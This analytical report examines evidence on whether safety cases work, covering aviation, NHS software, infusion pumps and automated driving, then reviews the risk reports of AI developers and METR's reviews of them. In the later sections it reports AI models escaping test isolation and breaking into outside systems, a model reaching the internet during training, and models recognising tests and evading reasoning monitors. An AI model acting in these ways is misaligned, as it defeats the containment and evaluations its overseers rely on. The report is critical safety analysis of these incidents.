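Because investigators study only failures, their reports can make a bad safety case look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 100 aircraft types have good safety cases and 100 have bad ones, and that over 20 years one type in the first group and four in the second suffer a disaster. Investigators would find a bad safety case in 80% of the disasters. Yet 96% of the types with bad cases would have had no disaster, and nobody would have examined their safety cases in the same detail.

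Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Haddon-Cave called the loss of XV230 an accident waiting to happen, but Nimrods had flown for about 17 years with the permanent refuelling equipment. Before the fire, H73 was one of many open hazards, whereas anyone who reads the list now knows which entry to look for. A fairer test would be to give reviewers the safety cases of several old systems, without saying which ones later failed, and ask them to pick out the dangerous ones.

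Investigators may also disagree about the cause. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that most of XV230's wreckage disappeared after the crash and that BAE Systems said the cause would never finally be determined. British and American air safety agencies nevertheless confirmed the military board's main conclusions about the fire. The deeper causes are more open to dispute. Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on changes that began in 1998, whereas a critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, blames an earlier policy of running down the airworthiness system. The site is partisan, but any investigator has to stop tracing causes at some point, and where they stop affects how much of the blame goes to the safety case.

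Major accidents are also too rare to compare approval methods statistically. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Suppose one approval method leads to a fatal crash every 3 million flights and a better one halves that rate. Researchers would need about 140 million flights under each method, and about 70 fatal crashes in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even this estimate assumes independent crashes, and the two 737 MAX crashes were not independent, because the same function was active in both.

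Counting less serious accidents provides more data, and the figures for both approaches are encouraging. Rushby reports that Britain had 561 boiler explosions and 636 deaths from them in the decade to 1875, but 317 explosions and 185 deaths in the decade to 1895. Inspection laws and engineering codes were spreading in that period. Reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of its adoption of safety cases.

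The boiler and offshore comparisons are both before-and-after, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. Boilers became safer partly because manufacturers started drilling rivet holes instead of punching them, and offshore companies had reason to be more careful after Piper Alpha whatever the regulations required. A fall in reportable accidents is also weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The Nimrod fleet's long flying record similarly reassured its reviewers but provided very little evidence about hazard H73.

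## Compliance records of regulated software in use

Compliance records cover many more products than accident investigations do, including products that have never hurt anyone. One of the largest concerns the English health service, where the manufacturer of a piece of software should produce a safety case under DCB0129, and each organisation that uses the software should produce its own under DCB0160.

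### Counting safety cases in the NHS

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests in early 2025 to 239 NHS organisations: 187 provider trusts (which mostly run hospitals and mental health services), 10 ambulance trusts and 42 integrated care boards (which plan local services). They asked each organisation how many digital health technologies it used, and how many of those had a safety case report under both standards, one or neither. No central body monitors compliance, so nobody knew these figures.

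By June, 204 organisations had replied, and 178 of them reported a combined 14,747 deployments. If 50 trusts use a program, it counts 50 times, because each trust has to assess it in its own setting.

| Safety case reports the organisation held | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and user's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| User's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
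| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. The median organisation held both reports for 25.6% of its technologies. The overall figure is lower, at 17.3%, because organisations with many systems generally documented a smaller share of them.

News coverage focused on "more than 10,000" technologies without documented assurance. The organisations reported 5,982, and the researchers reached the larger number by assuming that the 6,211 deployments with missing data were similar to the rest. The share with no safety case could be anywhere from 41%, if all of those deployments had at least one, to 83%, if none did.

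Organisations also counted different things. Provider trusts reported from 3 to 1,115 technologies, and one organisation included only its five core patient record systems. Another 25 organisations replied without figures, and some requests failed because the organisation had no central register of its clinical systems. Without a register, an organisation can't tell which systems it still has to assess.

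Full compliance is possible, at least on paper. Thirteen organisations, including a trust with 50 systems, held both reports for everything they used, while sixteen had none.

### What a missing safety case means

Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, objects to treating these figures as a measure of danger. Nobody has shown that the undocumented systems harm more patients. Some manufacturers may have written safety cases that hospitals never requested or didn't keep. Staff have used many older systems for so long that they largely know the risks, so writing a safety case now might only add paperwork.

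Pavard is right that the study measured which documents organisations held, not which ones existed. One organisation told the researchers that it didn't ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying software, because suppliers should provide it by default. It also said that it kept no record of whether they did. But a safety case in a supplier's files can't help a hospital that hasn't read it. If the maker of the patient-ranking software assumed that a nurse would check the queue every ten minutes, the hospital needs to know that before it plans its shifts.

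The argument about older systems is weaker. Oskrochi and colleagues list faults that went unnoticed for years, including errors in one version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates the risk of heart disease. These errors put at least 260,000 people in the wrong risk group between 2009 and 2016. The Nimrod aircraft's fault similarly went unnoticed through 30 years of flying. However, the QRISK2 example doesn't show that a safety case would have caught the errors.

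Better incident data could help settle the dispute. *How tick-box compliance risks patients’ lives* (Mawson, 2026) says that the NHS doesn't record incidents in a way that shows how many involve poorly assured software. *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (Flashman, 2026) calls for digital incidents to be linked to the national service that collects patient safety reports. Researchers could then compare incident rates for similar systems with and without safety cases, although hospitals that write safety cases may also be better at reporting incidents.

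Several people in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Two of the study's four authors provide clinical safety services, Mawson founded a digital health consultancy, and Pavard's firm sells compliance advice. This matters more for their interpretations than for the counts, which came from the NHS organisations.

### Documents of unknown quality

The study did not assess the quality of the safety cases. It describes some that were barely changed from a template, some that hospitals copied whole from elsewhere, and some that nobody updated after the software changed. Mawson has seen hazard logs that support a safety claim with a single word. The share of deployments with two sound safety cases is therefore probably below 17.3%.

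The standards don't define what makes a safety case good or provide for anyone to audit its quality. They do require a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained to oversee the work, but that training typically takes only 9 to 12 hours. Oskrochi and colleagues say that an effective officer also needs the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase.

Frimley Health, an NHS trust, halted plans to try Epic software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, after concerns about whether the software met the requirements for low-risk medical devices. Mawson credits the trust's risk management process with finding a difference between what the supplier claimed and what it could prove. The episode illustrates that claims of conformity need as much sceptical scrutiny as safety cases do.

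THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* examined 13 safety cases for clinical pathways, meaning the steps in a patient's care, and drew on 143 interviews. Health workers liked having the hazards in one document, and writing the safety cases sometimes uncovered hazards nobody had known about. But teams often struggled with risk analysis methods. The safety cases didn't concern software, and the interviews can't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

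### Why the work does not get done

In August 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up in *BMJ Innovations*, based on the free-text answers to their requests and on new figures about staff. According to BMJ Group, they identified four causes of low compliance: people misunderstood the standards, organisations had poor systems for overseeing safety, the assurance process didn't work well, and managers treated the safety officer's role as an extra duty for someone with another job.

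Provider trusts averaged 1.3 full-time safety officers and reported an average of 107 deployments, or about 82 per officer. With 220 working days a year, each officer would have less than three days per deployment for the initial assessment, every update and any incident. The real figure is probably lower, because officers' other duties often take up the time. Eleven organisations gave the role to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who had authority but little time.

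The researchers had only short written answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so they can't say how much each cause contributes. They recommend that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers in England, enforce the standards. They would also combine central assessment of products with local risk management. Pavard opposes a large increase in the number of safety officers but also wants organisations to share assessments, because officers across the country keep documenting the same training needs and technical requirements.

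The standards don't yet impose the strict legal duty that the 2025 study describes. Amendments to the law now allow such a duty, including for IT suppliers, but NHS England explains that the current versions of the standards don't use these powers.

The focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 wanted to keep mandatory standards and called for clearer consequences for ignoring them. In a public consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked which kinds of support, such as templates, training or product certification, would help organisations comply. It also invited general suggestions on oversight, but none of the 41 questions proposed penalties. Another question was whether older systems should be allowed to rely on a record of safe use. That would save work, but a good record is weak evidence if the NHS can't connect incidents to the software involved.

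The NHS figures are evidence about both standards and safety cases, because DCB0129 and DCB0160 are standards that require a safety case. The standards didn't ensure that organisations produced the documents or that anyone made or read the safety argument. The figures are little evidence of which method works better when people follow it. British nuclear operators also write safety cases, but a regulator can stop them from operating without an adequate one.

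### Infusion pumps and the FDA

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 through 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, including many injuries and deaths. RAPS's *Tired of Problems with Infusion Pumps* quotes the agency's finding of problems with the software, reliability, manufacturing and use of pumps from a range of manufacturers.

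Most infusion pumps reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This procedure can go wrong if the earlier device has an unnoticed flaw, or if small differences between the two devices matter more than they seem to. In April 2010 the FDA proposed that pump makers also submit a safety assurance case, its name for a safety case. It tested the idea before issuing its final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014.

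According to the FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the assurance case should cover hazards from software, hardware, electricity, chemicals and users' mistakes, among other sources. Suppose a nurse types 10 instead of 1.0 and a pump displays a warning. The manufacturer would have to show that the warning appears and that a busy nurse notices it. Comparing the pump with an older one might miss the problem if both had the same confusing keypad.

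The recommendation applies to both new and modified pumps, so a reviewer may see the argument again after an important update. The amount of detail should depend on the risk, the pump's complexity and how well people understand its hazards. Unlike the NHS, the FDA reads the argument before the product goes on sale. According to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA also continues to inspect manufacturers and monitor reports of harm.

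It is hard to tell whether the assurance cases made pumps safer. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* counted the most serious recalls from 2001 to 2017. They peaked in 2013, three years after the draft guidance, and then gradually declined. The decline started before the final guidance, and hospitals kept using pumps that the FDA had cleared under the old rules. Closer FDA scrutiny may also have caused some of the earlier recalls by exposing faults that manufacturers would otherwise have missed.

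Pumps remained a problem after the guidance. *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* reports that pumps accounted for 10 of 32 FDA device recalls in 2020. The total of 32 is so small that it probably includes only the most serious class of recall. A better test of assurance cases would compare the rate of serious faults per pump in use before and after the guidance, and separate pumps that had an assurance case from those that didn't.

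### Recalls of devices cleared by comparison

Critics of 510(k) clearance often cite recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* summarises a study in which 80 of the 113 most serious American recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved devices cleared this way. But 510(k) devices are far more common than those that go through premarket approval, which is stricter and requires the manufacturer to prove that the device itself is safe and effective. The same review reports that about 93% of submissions from 2003 to 2007 used the 510(k) route.

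*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed devices from 2008 to 2017 and calculated the risk of recall per device. The 510(k) devices accounted for 97.3% of recall events, but each was less likely to be recalled than the other devices in the study.

| Chance of recall within nine years | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any recall | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Most serious class | 0.9% | 5.8% |

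These figures don't show that comparison is the better method. The FDA generally reserves premarket approval for devices that can do the most harm, such as heart valves, so those devices would probably have more serious recalls under any procedure.

*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* seems to show the opposite. For orthopaedic products at 20 large companies, it cites recall rates of 17.8% for 510(k) clearances and 1.6% for premarket approvals. The second rate looks much lower because the paper counts each approved change to an existing device as a separate product. It counts 7,789 premarket approvals at those companies over about two decades, but the FDA received only 217 original applications of this kind from 2003 to 2007, so most of the 7,789 must be changes to existing devices.

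None of these studies separates software from other devices, so they can't show whether comparison is a safe way to clear software. Caution is warranted because a small change in code can completely alter a program's behaviour. In the 737 MAX, a series of changes added up to a danger that nobody assessed as a whole. An AI developer makes a similar comparison if it argues that a new model is safe because it resembles the last one.

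### Automated driving

Automated driving is the closest of these examples to advanced AI, because the vehicles use machine learning to interpret their surroundings and they encounter situations that no engineer listed in advance. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including sensor faults, training data, maintenance and the behaviour of people near the vehicle, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

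The list helps prevent forgotten hazards, because a company has to explain why a topic doesn't apply before leaving it out. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the argument still holds once vehicles are on the road. For example, if a company claims that its cars almost never brake hard for imaginary obstacles, it should count how often they do. A rise in the count would be evidence against the claim even if nobody had been hurt.

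In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation that would make a safety case part of vehicle approval. It sent the text to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. A manufacturer would also need an audited system for managing safety, and would have to monitor its vehicles in use and report safety problems. Authorities would rely on track and road tests as well, so the safety case would be one of several kinds of evidence, much as it is for British nuclear equipment.

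Authorities have little experience reviewing safety cases in this form. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and regulators have learned more from crashes. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

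Pulling over after a crash is normally a safeguard, and a safety case would probably have listed it as one, though a good reviewer could have asked when it would be dangerous. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California had by then suspended its driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Regulators learned that they need video and vehicle data as well as the company's own summary.

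Software faults can also repeat quickly, since every vehicle running the same software can make the same mistake, although the company can also correct them all. In December 2023, two cars operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars misjudged how it would move. Waymo changed the software across its fleet and later filed a recall.

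### What carries over to frontier AI

| | NHS software | US infusion pumps | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Organisations must have regard to the standards, but nobody routinely checks | The FDA can refuse clearance | Authorities could refuse approval under the UN text; US regulators mostly act after vehicles are on the road |
| Reviewers | About one full-time safety officer per organisation, often with other duties | FDA staff, paid partly from manufacturers' fees | National authorities and the technical organisations they appoint |
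| Incident reports | Don't show which incidents involve poorly assured software | Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | US companies must report certain crashes; the UN text adds monitoring in use |

A power like the FDA's to refuse a product would be easier to apply to frontier AI developers than to the thousands of systems in the NHS, since only a few companies build the most capable models. One regulator could hold a safety case for each model and know at once if one was missing. The main difficulty would be finishing each review before the next release.

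The businesses that use these models are far more numerous, and their position is closer to that of NHS trusts. If the law requires a safety case from every customer but provides no reviewers, many probably won't write one, judging by the NHS figures. A central body could review the model and its known hazards once, so that each customer would assess only what is specific to its own use. Oskrochi et al. and Pavard both support this kind of sharing for health software, though they disagree on other points.

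Fees on developers could pay for reviewers, as they partly do at the FDA. Money alone won't provide enough people who understand both AI and safety arguments, but the NHS's experience is a reason not to let the work depend on a clinician's spare hours.

Incident reporting is harder to apply to advanced AI. The FDA acted on pumps after tens of thousands of reports, but a regulator can't wait for that many AI catastrophes. It would need reports of near misses, such as a user getting past a safeguard or a model leaving its test environment. In the UK, a national commission recommended continuous monitoring of medical AI devices in real use and public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to National Health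 Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

Near-miss reports would be most useful if the developer had to link each one to a claim in its safety case, as UL 4600 requires for on-road measurements. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches 99% of attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, and an outside audit finds that it caught 80 out of 100. The regulator could ask the developer to correct the claim, strengthen the monitoring or restrict access to the model without waiting for a successful attack.

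## Safety arguments that AI developers have published

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published documents in which they argue that the risk from particular models is acceptable, or describe how they decide whether it is. These documents give more detail than a survey can, but the companies choose what to publish, so nobody can use them to estimate how often safety arguments are wrong. The most informative ones come with a review by METR, which sometimes saw evidence that the public did not.

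### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. One section deals with automated research. The worry is that AI able to do researchers' work could speed up technology, including AI itself, faster than people can make it safe. Anthropic's top claim was that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. It argued as follows:

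1. Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it serves as an early sign of what models can do in other fields.
3. The model is therefore not close to fully automating research in any key field.

This is an inability argument. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for those tests to rule out any capability, so the first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

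METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and 49% would have given the same answer. A heading above the question referred to capabilities that Anthropic did not expect. Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

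One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. Anthropic's report still stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also disputed the argument's logic, saying that progress could accelerate enormously without full automation if AI ran every experiment and people chose only the direction of research.

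METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The record of public use didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it is weak evidence about rare disasters, just as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying were.

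METR's review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer, and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. It also recommended a larger survey that offered an answer such as "below 1%". But METR began work on 6 March and did not publish until 8 May. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had described a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

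METR had much more access when it reviewed the next report, from August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious because METR doubted a claim about capability in November, whereas in May it had accepted Anthropic's claim about what the model could do and criticised the evidence.

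### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards reduced to show everything the models could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a research model OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible.

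Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents, all in environments run by other organisations. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and what period the review covered, or confirmed that there were no other incidents. The office also asked how close one model came to obtaining funds.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. A tester who ran 3,000 similar trials before release would have had about a 6% chance of seeing an incident. A company that runs a million trials a year would expect about 21. The true rate may be higher, because the review could have missed some incidents.

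Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company responded. Anthropic added automated monitoring to its high-risk training environments and kept some of them closed until staff could review them by hand. It also extended monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

These incidents expose a gap in both methods. Under the AI Act, a company assesses a high-risk product before selling it, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was never meant for sale. A safety case written to justify a release would also have come too late to prevent that incident.

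### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has argued since 2025 that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the first of these arguments, in which Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) agreed in March. METR's main objection was to Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests of how the model behaves. The model might have recognised some of the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

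In April, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. In June it corrected a system card, a document that describes a model's test results and safeguards. The summary had mistakenly called the alignment risk of two new releases "low", while the body said "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). Seven weeks later the company raised the rating to "low". Anthropic explained in a later system card that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

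Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out this argument much as a safety case would, with eight numbered claims, some of which have supporting claims. The table gives slightly simplified versions of five of these claims.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| The models have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
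| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such hidden, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen | Yes |

The last row is the claim that the list of hazards is complete.

The "very unlikely" in the second row rests on four claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Each claim is only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the claims being largely independent. Suppose that relying on any one of them would wrongly clear one dangerous model in five. If the four were independent, they would all clear the same dangerous model only about once in 600 times.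 But if all four relied on tests that the model could recognise, they might all fail together one time in five. Anthropic lists such test awareness among the limitations of its argument.

The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. A model could find gaps in an argument, but its review is least trustworthy if Anthropic's models have harmful aims that nobody has noticed, which is the situation the report is meant to rule out.

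### A danger that OpenAI could not rule out

In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it decided to slow down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

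After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached this "Critical" level, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The rating mattered because, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't intend to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

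OpenAI could now justify releasing Astra only by arguing that its safeguards would contain the danger. Buhl and colleagues had predicted that developers in general would reach this point. Such an argument is harder to support with tests, because attackers keep trying new methods. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's measures include restricting some cyber capabilities to security experts it has vetted, so the company also has to show that its vetting works and that nobody steals an approved user's account.

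Safeguards also have to be switched on. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that these filters had been off for eleven months in about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It still rated the risk no higher than "low".

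The number of chats doesn't show how much danger there was, since most contractors have no interest in weapons. But the gap shows how a safeguards argument can fail even when the safeguard has no flaw. Even if the filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests in a test, they would give no protection on a service where nobody had turned them on. A reviewer could catch this by asking for regular records from every service that uses the model.

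### OpenAI's staged reviews

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues had earlier written that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They listed basic open problems, including how to word the top claim and how far test results apply to new situations.

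OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
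| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | The model's alignment, filters and investigation of suspected misuse |

OpenAI's safety argument changes as a model moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI says that it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models test the isolation. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can affect the company's own systems directly and isolation no longer protects them, so the first review has to establish that the model behaves well enough to leave isolation. Part of the evidence comes from replaying records of past programming work to see how the new model would act.

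An incident occurred at the research stage on 20 September, when a model gained limited access to the internet during training. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers in two independent layers.

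OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That wouldn't have helped much in the September incident, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. A more important change is that the system now stops the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In a similar incident, the model might still go undetected for up to 15 minutes, so faster monitoring would now save more time than a faster shutdown.

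OpenAI's approach partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start with a finished model, because a review before training continues can still change the training. But the September and November documents describe a process without setting out the full argument for a particular model. An outsider can check whether the stages are sensible, but not whether Astra's evidence was good enough to pass them.

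### Does EU law cover tests before release?

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

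The argument has a clear basis in Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. An internal test of a model that nobody plans to sell seems to fit this exemption well.

One possible reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accident well. The stronger reply is that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That duty would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. Companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to models they eventually sell, and that it requires them to consider the development of those models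 in hindsight.

Even if the exemption applies, it doesn't permit a company to break into someone else's computers, because Article 2 also requires exempt research to follow other EU law. The dispute is about whether the AI Office can use its powers under the AI Act.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU rules and a Californian law. The framework covers models released to the public and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight, so OpenAI already accepts that some risks before release belong in its regulatory documents. To cover the other risks before release, a regulator could require a safety case before a dangerous test begins. The top claim would be about how well the test environment is isolated, and the developer could support it without predicting how customers will use the finished model.

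### Tests that models recognise

Most of the arguments above depend on behavioral tests or monitoring of the model, and findings from late 2026 weaken both.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

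Tests could understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 100 real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. In 1,000 tests, a tester would expect to see ten cases of misbehaviour if the model recognised none of the tests, and two if it recognised 80% of them. If it recognised 99%, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and the tester might conclude that the model was safe.

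Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues its own aims, has a related weakness. The company argued that the models it tested could not scheme effectively because they did poorly in tests of stealth and situational awareness. The same argument would be difficult to make for a model that often recognises when it is being tested.

Monitoring could compensate for weaker tests, because a monitor also watches the model when it isn't being tested. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads this can notice a harmful plan early. But the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the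 institute instructed models to attempt simulated escapes from weak test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. According to the institute, no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

These results make a safety case harder to support, because when a monitor flags nothing, either nothing harmful happened or the monitor missed it. They don't show that models are hiding harmful plans in ordinary use. OpenAI now measures how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before release. A safety case could depend on that measurement and lapse if the result fell below a stated level.

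Standards have the same problem. If a model recognises a test that a standard requires, passing it is weaker evidence that the model is safe. A log of the model's actions may also not show a person what it was trying to do. A reviewer can use the new findings to challenge a safety case immediately, but a company that follows a published standard can keep passing the old test until the committee revises the standard.

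### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the Commission rejected for use under the AI Act. OpenAI lists the standard in its governance framework among those that inform its approach, which is a weaker claim than saying it is certified.

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit its management system. The auditors check that the company has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. They return periodically to check again. The company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk is acceptable.

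The certificate therefore provides almost no information on the questions in the risk reports. It doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, whether Astra can break into a well-protected network, or whether a model recognises when it is being tested. If a certified company discovered that its new model had reached a critical level of cyber capability, its certificate would stay the same as long as the company followed its procedures for handling the discovery.

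A management system should be better at preventing lapses such as the gap in Anthropic's filters. Somebody should have been responsible for checking that the filters were on, and an internal audit should have found that they were off. Anthropic's certificate was probably in force during those eleven months, although it may not have covered the contractors' service. Auditors also work from samples, so they could easily miss one service among many. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to accept a certificate as proof that a particular safeguard is working.

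### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic decides which outside organisations see its private evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz commented on that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of the August report under its own agreements with Anthropic. The terms of those agreements varied (see table).

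| What METR reviewed in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| February report on automated research (published in May) | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or block it; redacted nothing |
| August report on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact or block it; redacted nothing |
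| August report on automated research (November) | A private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release (November) | The model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final text |

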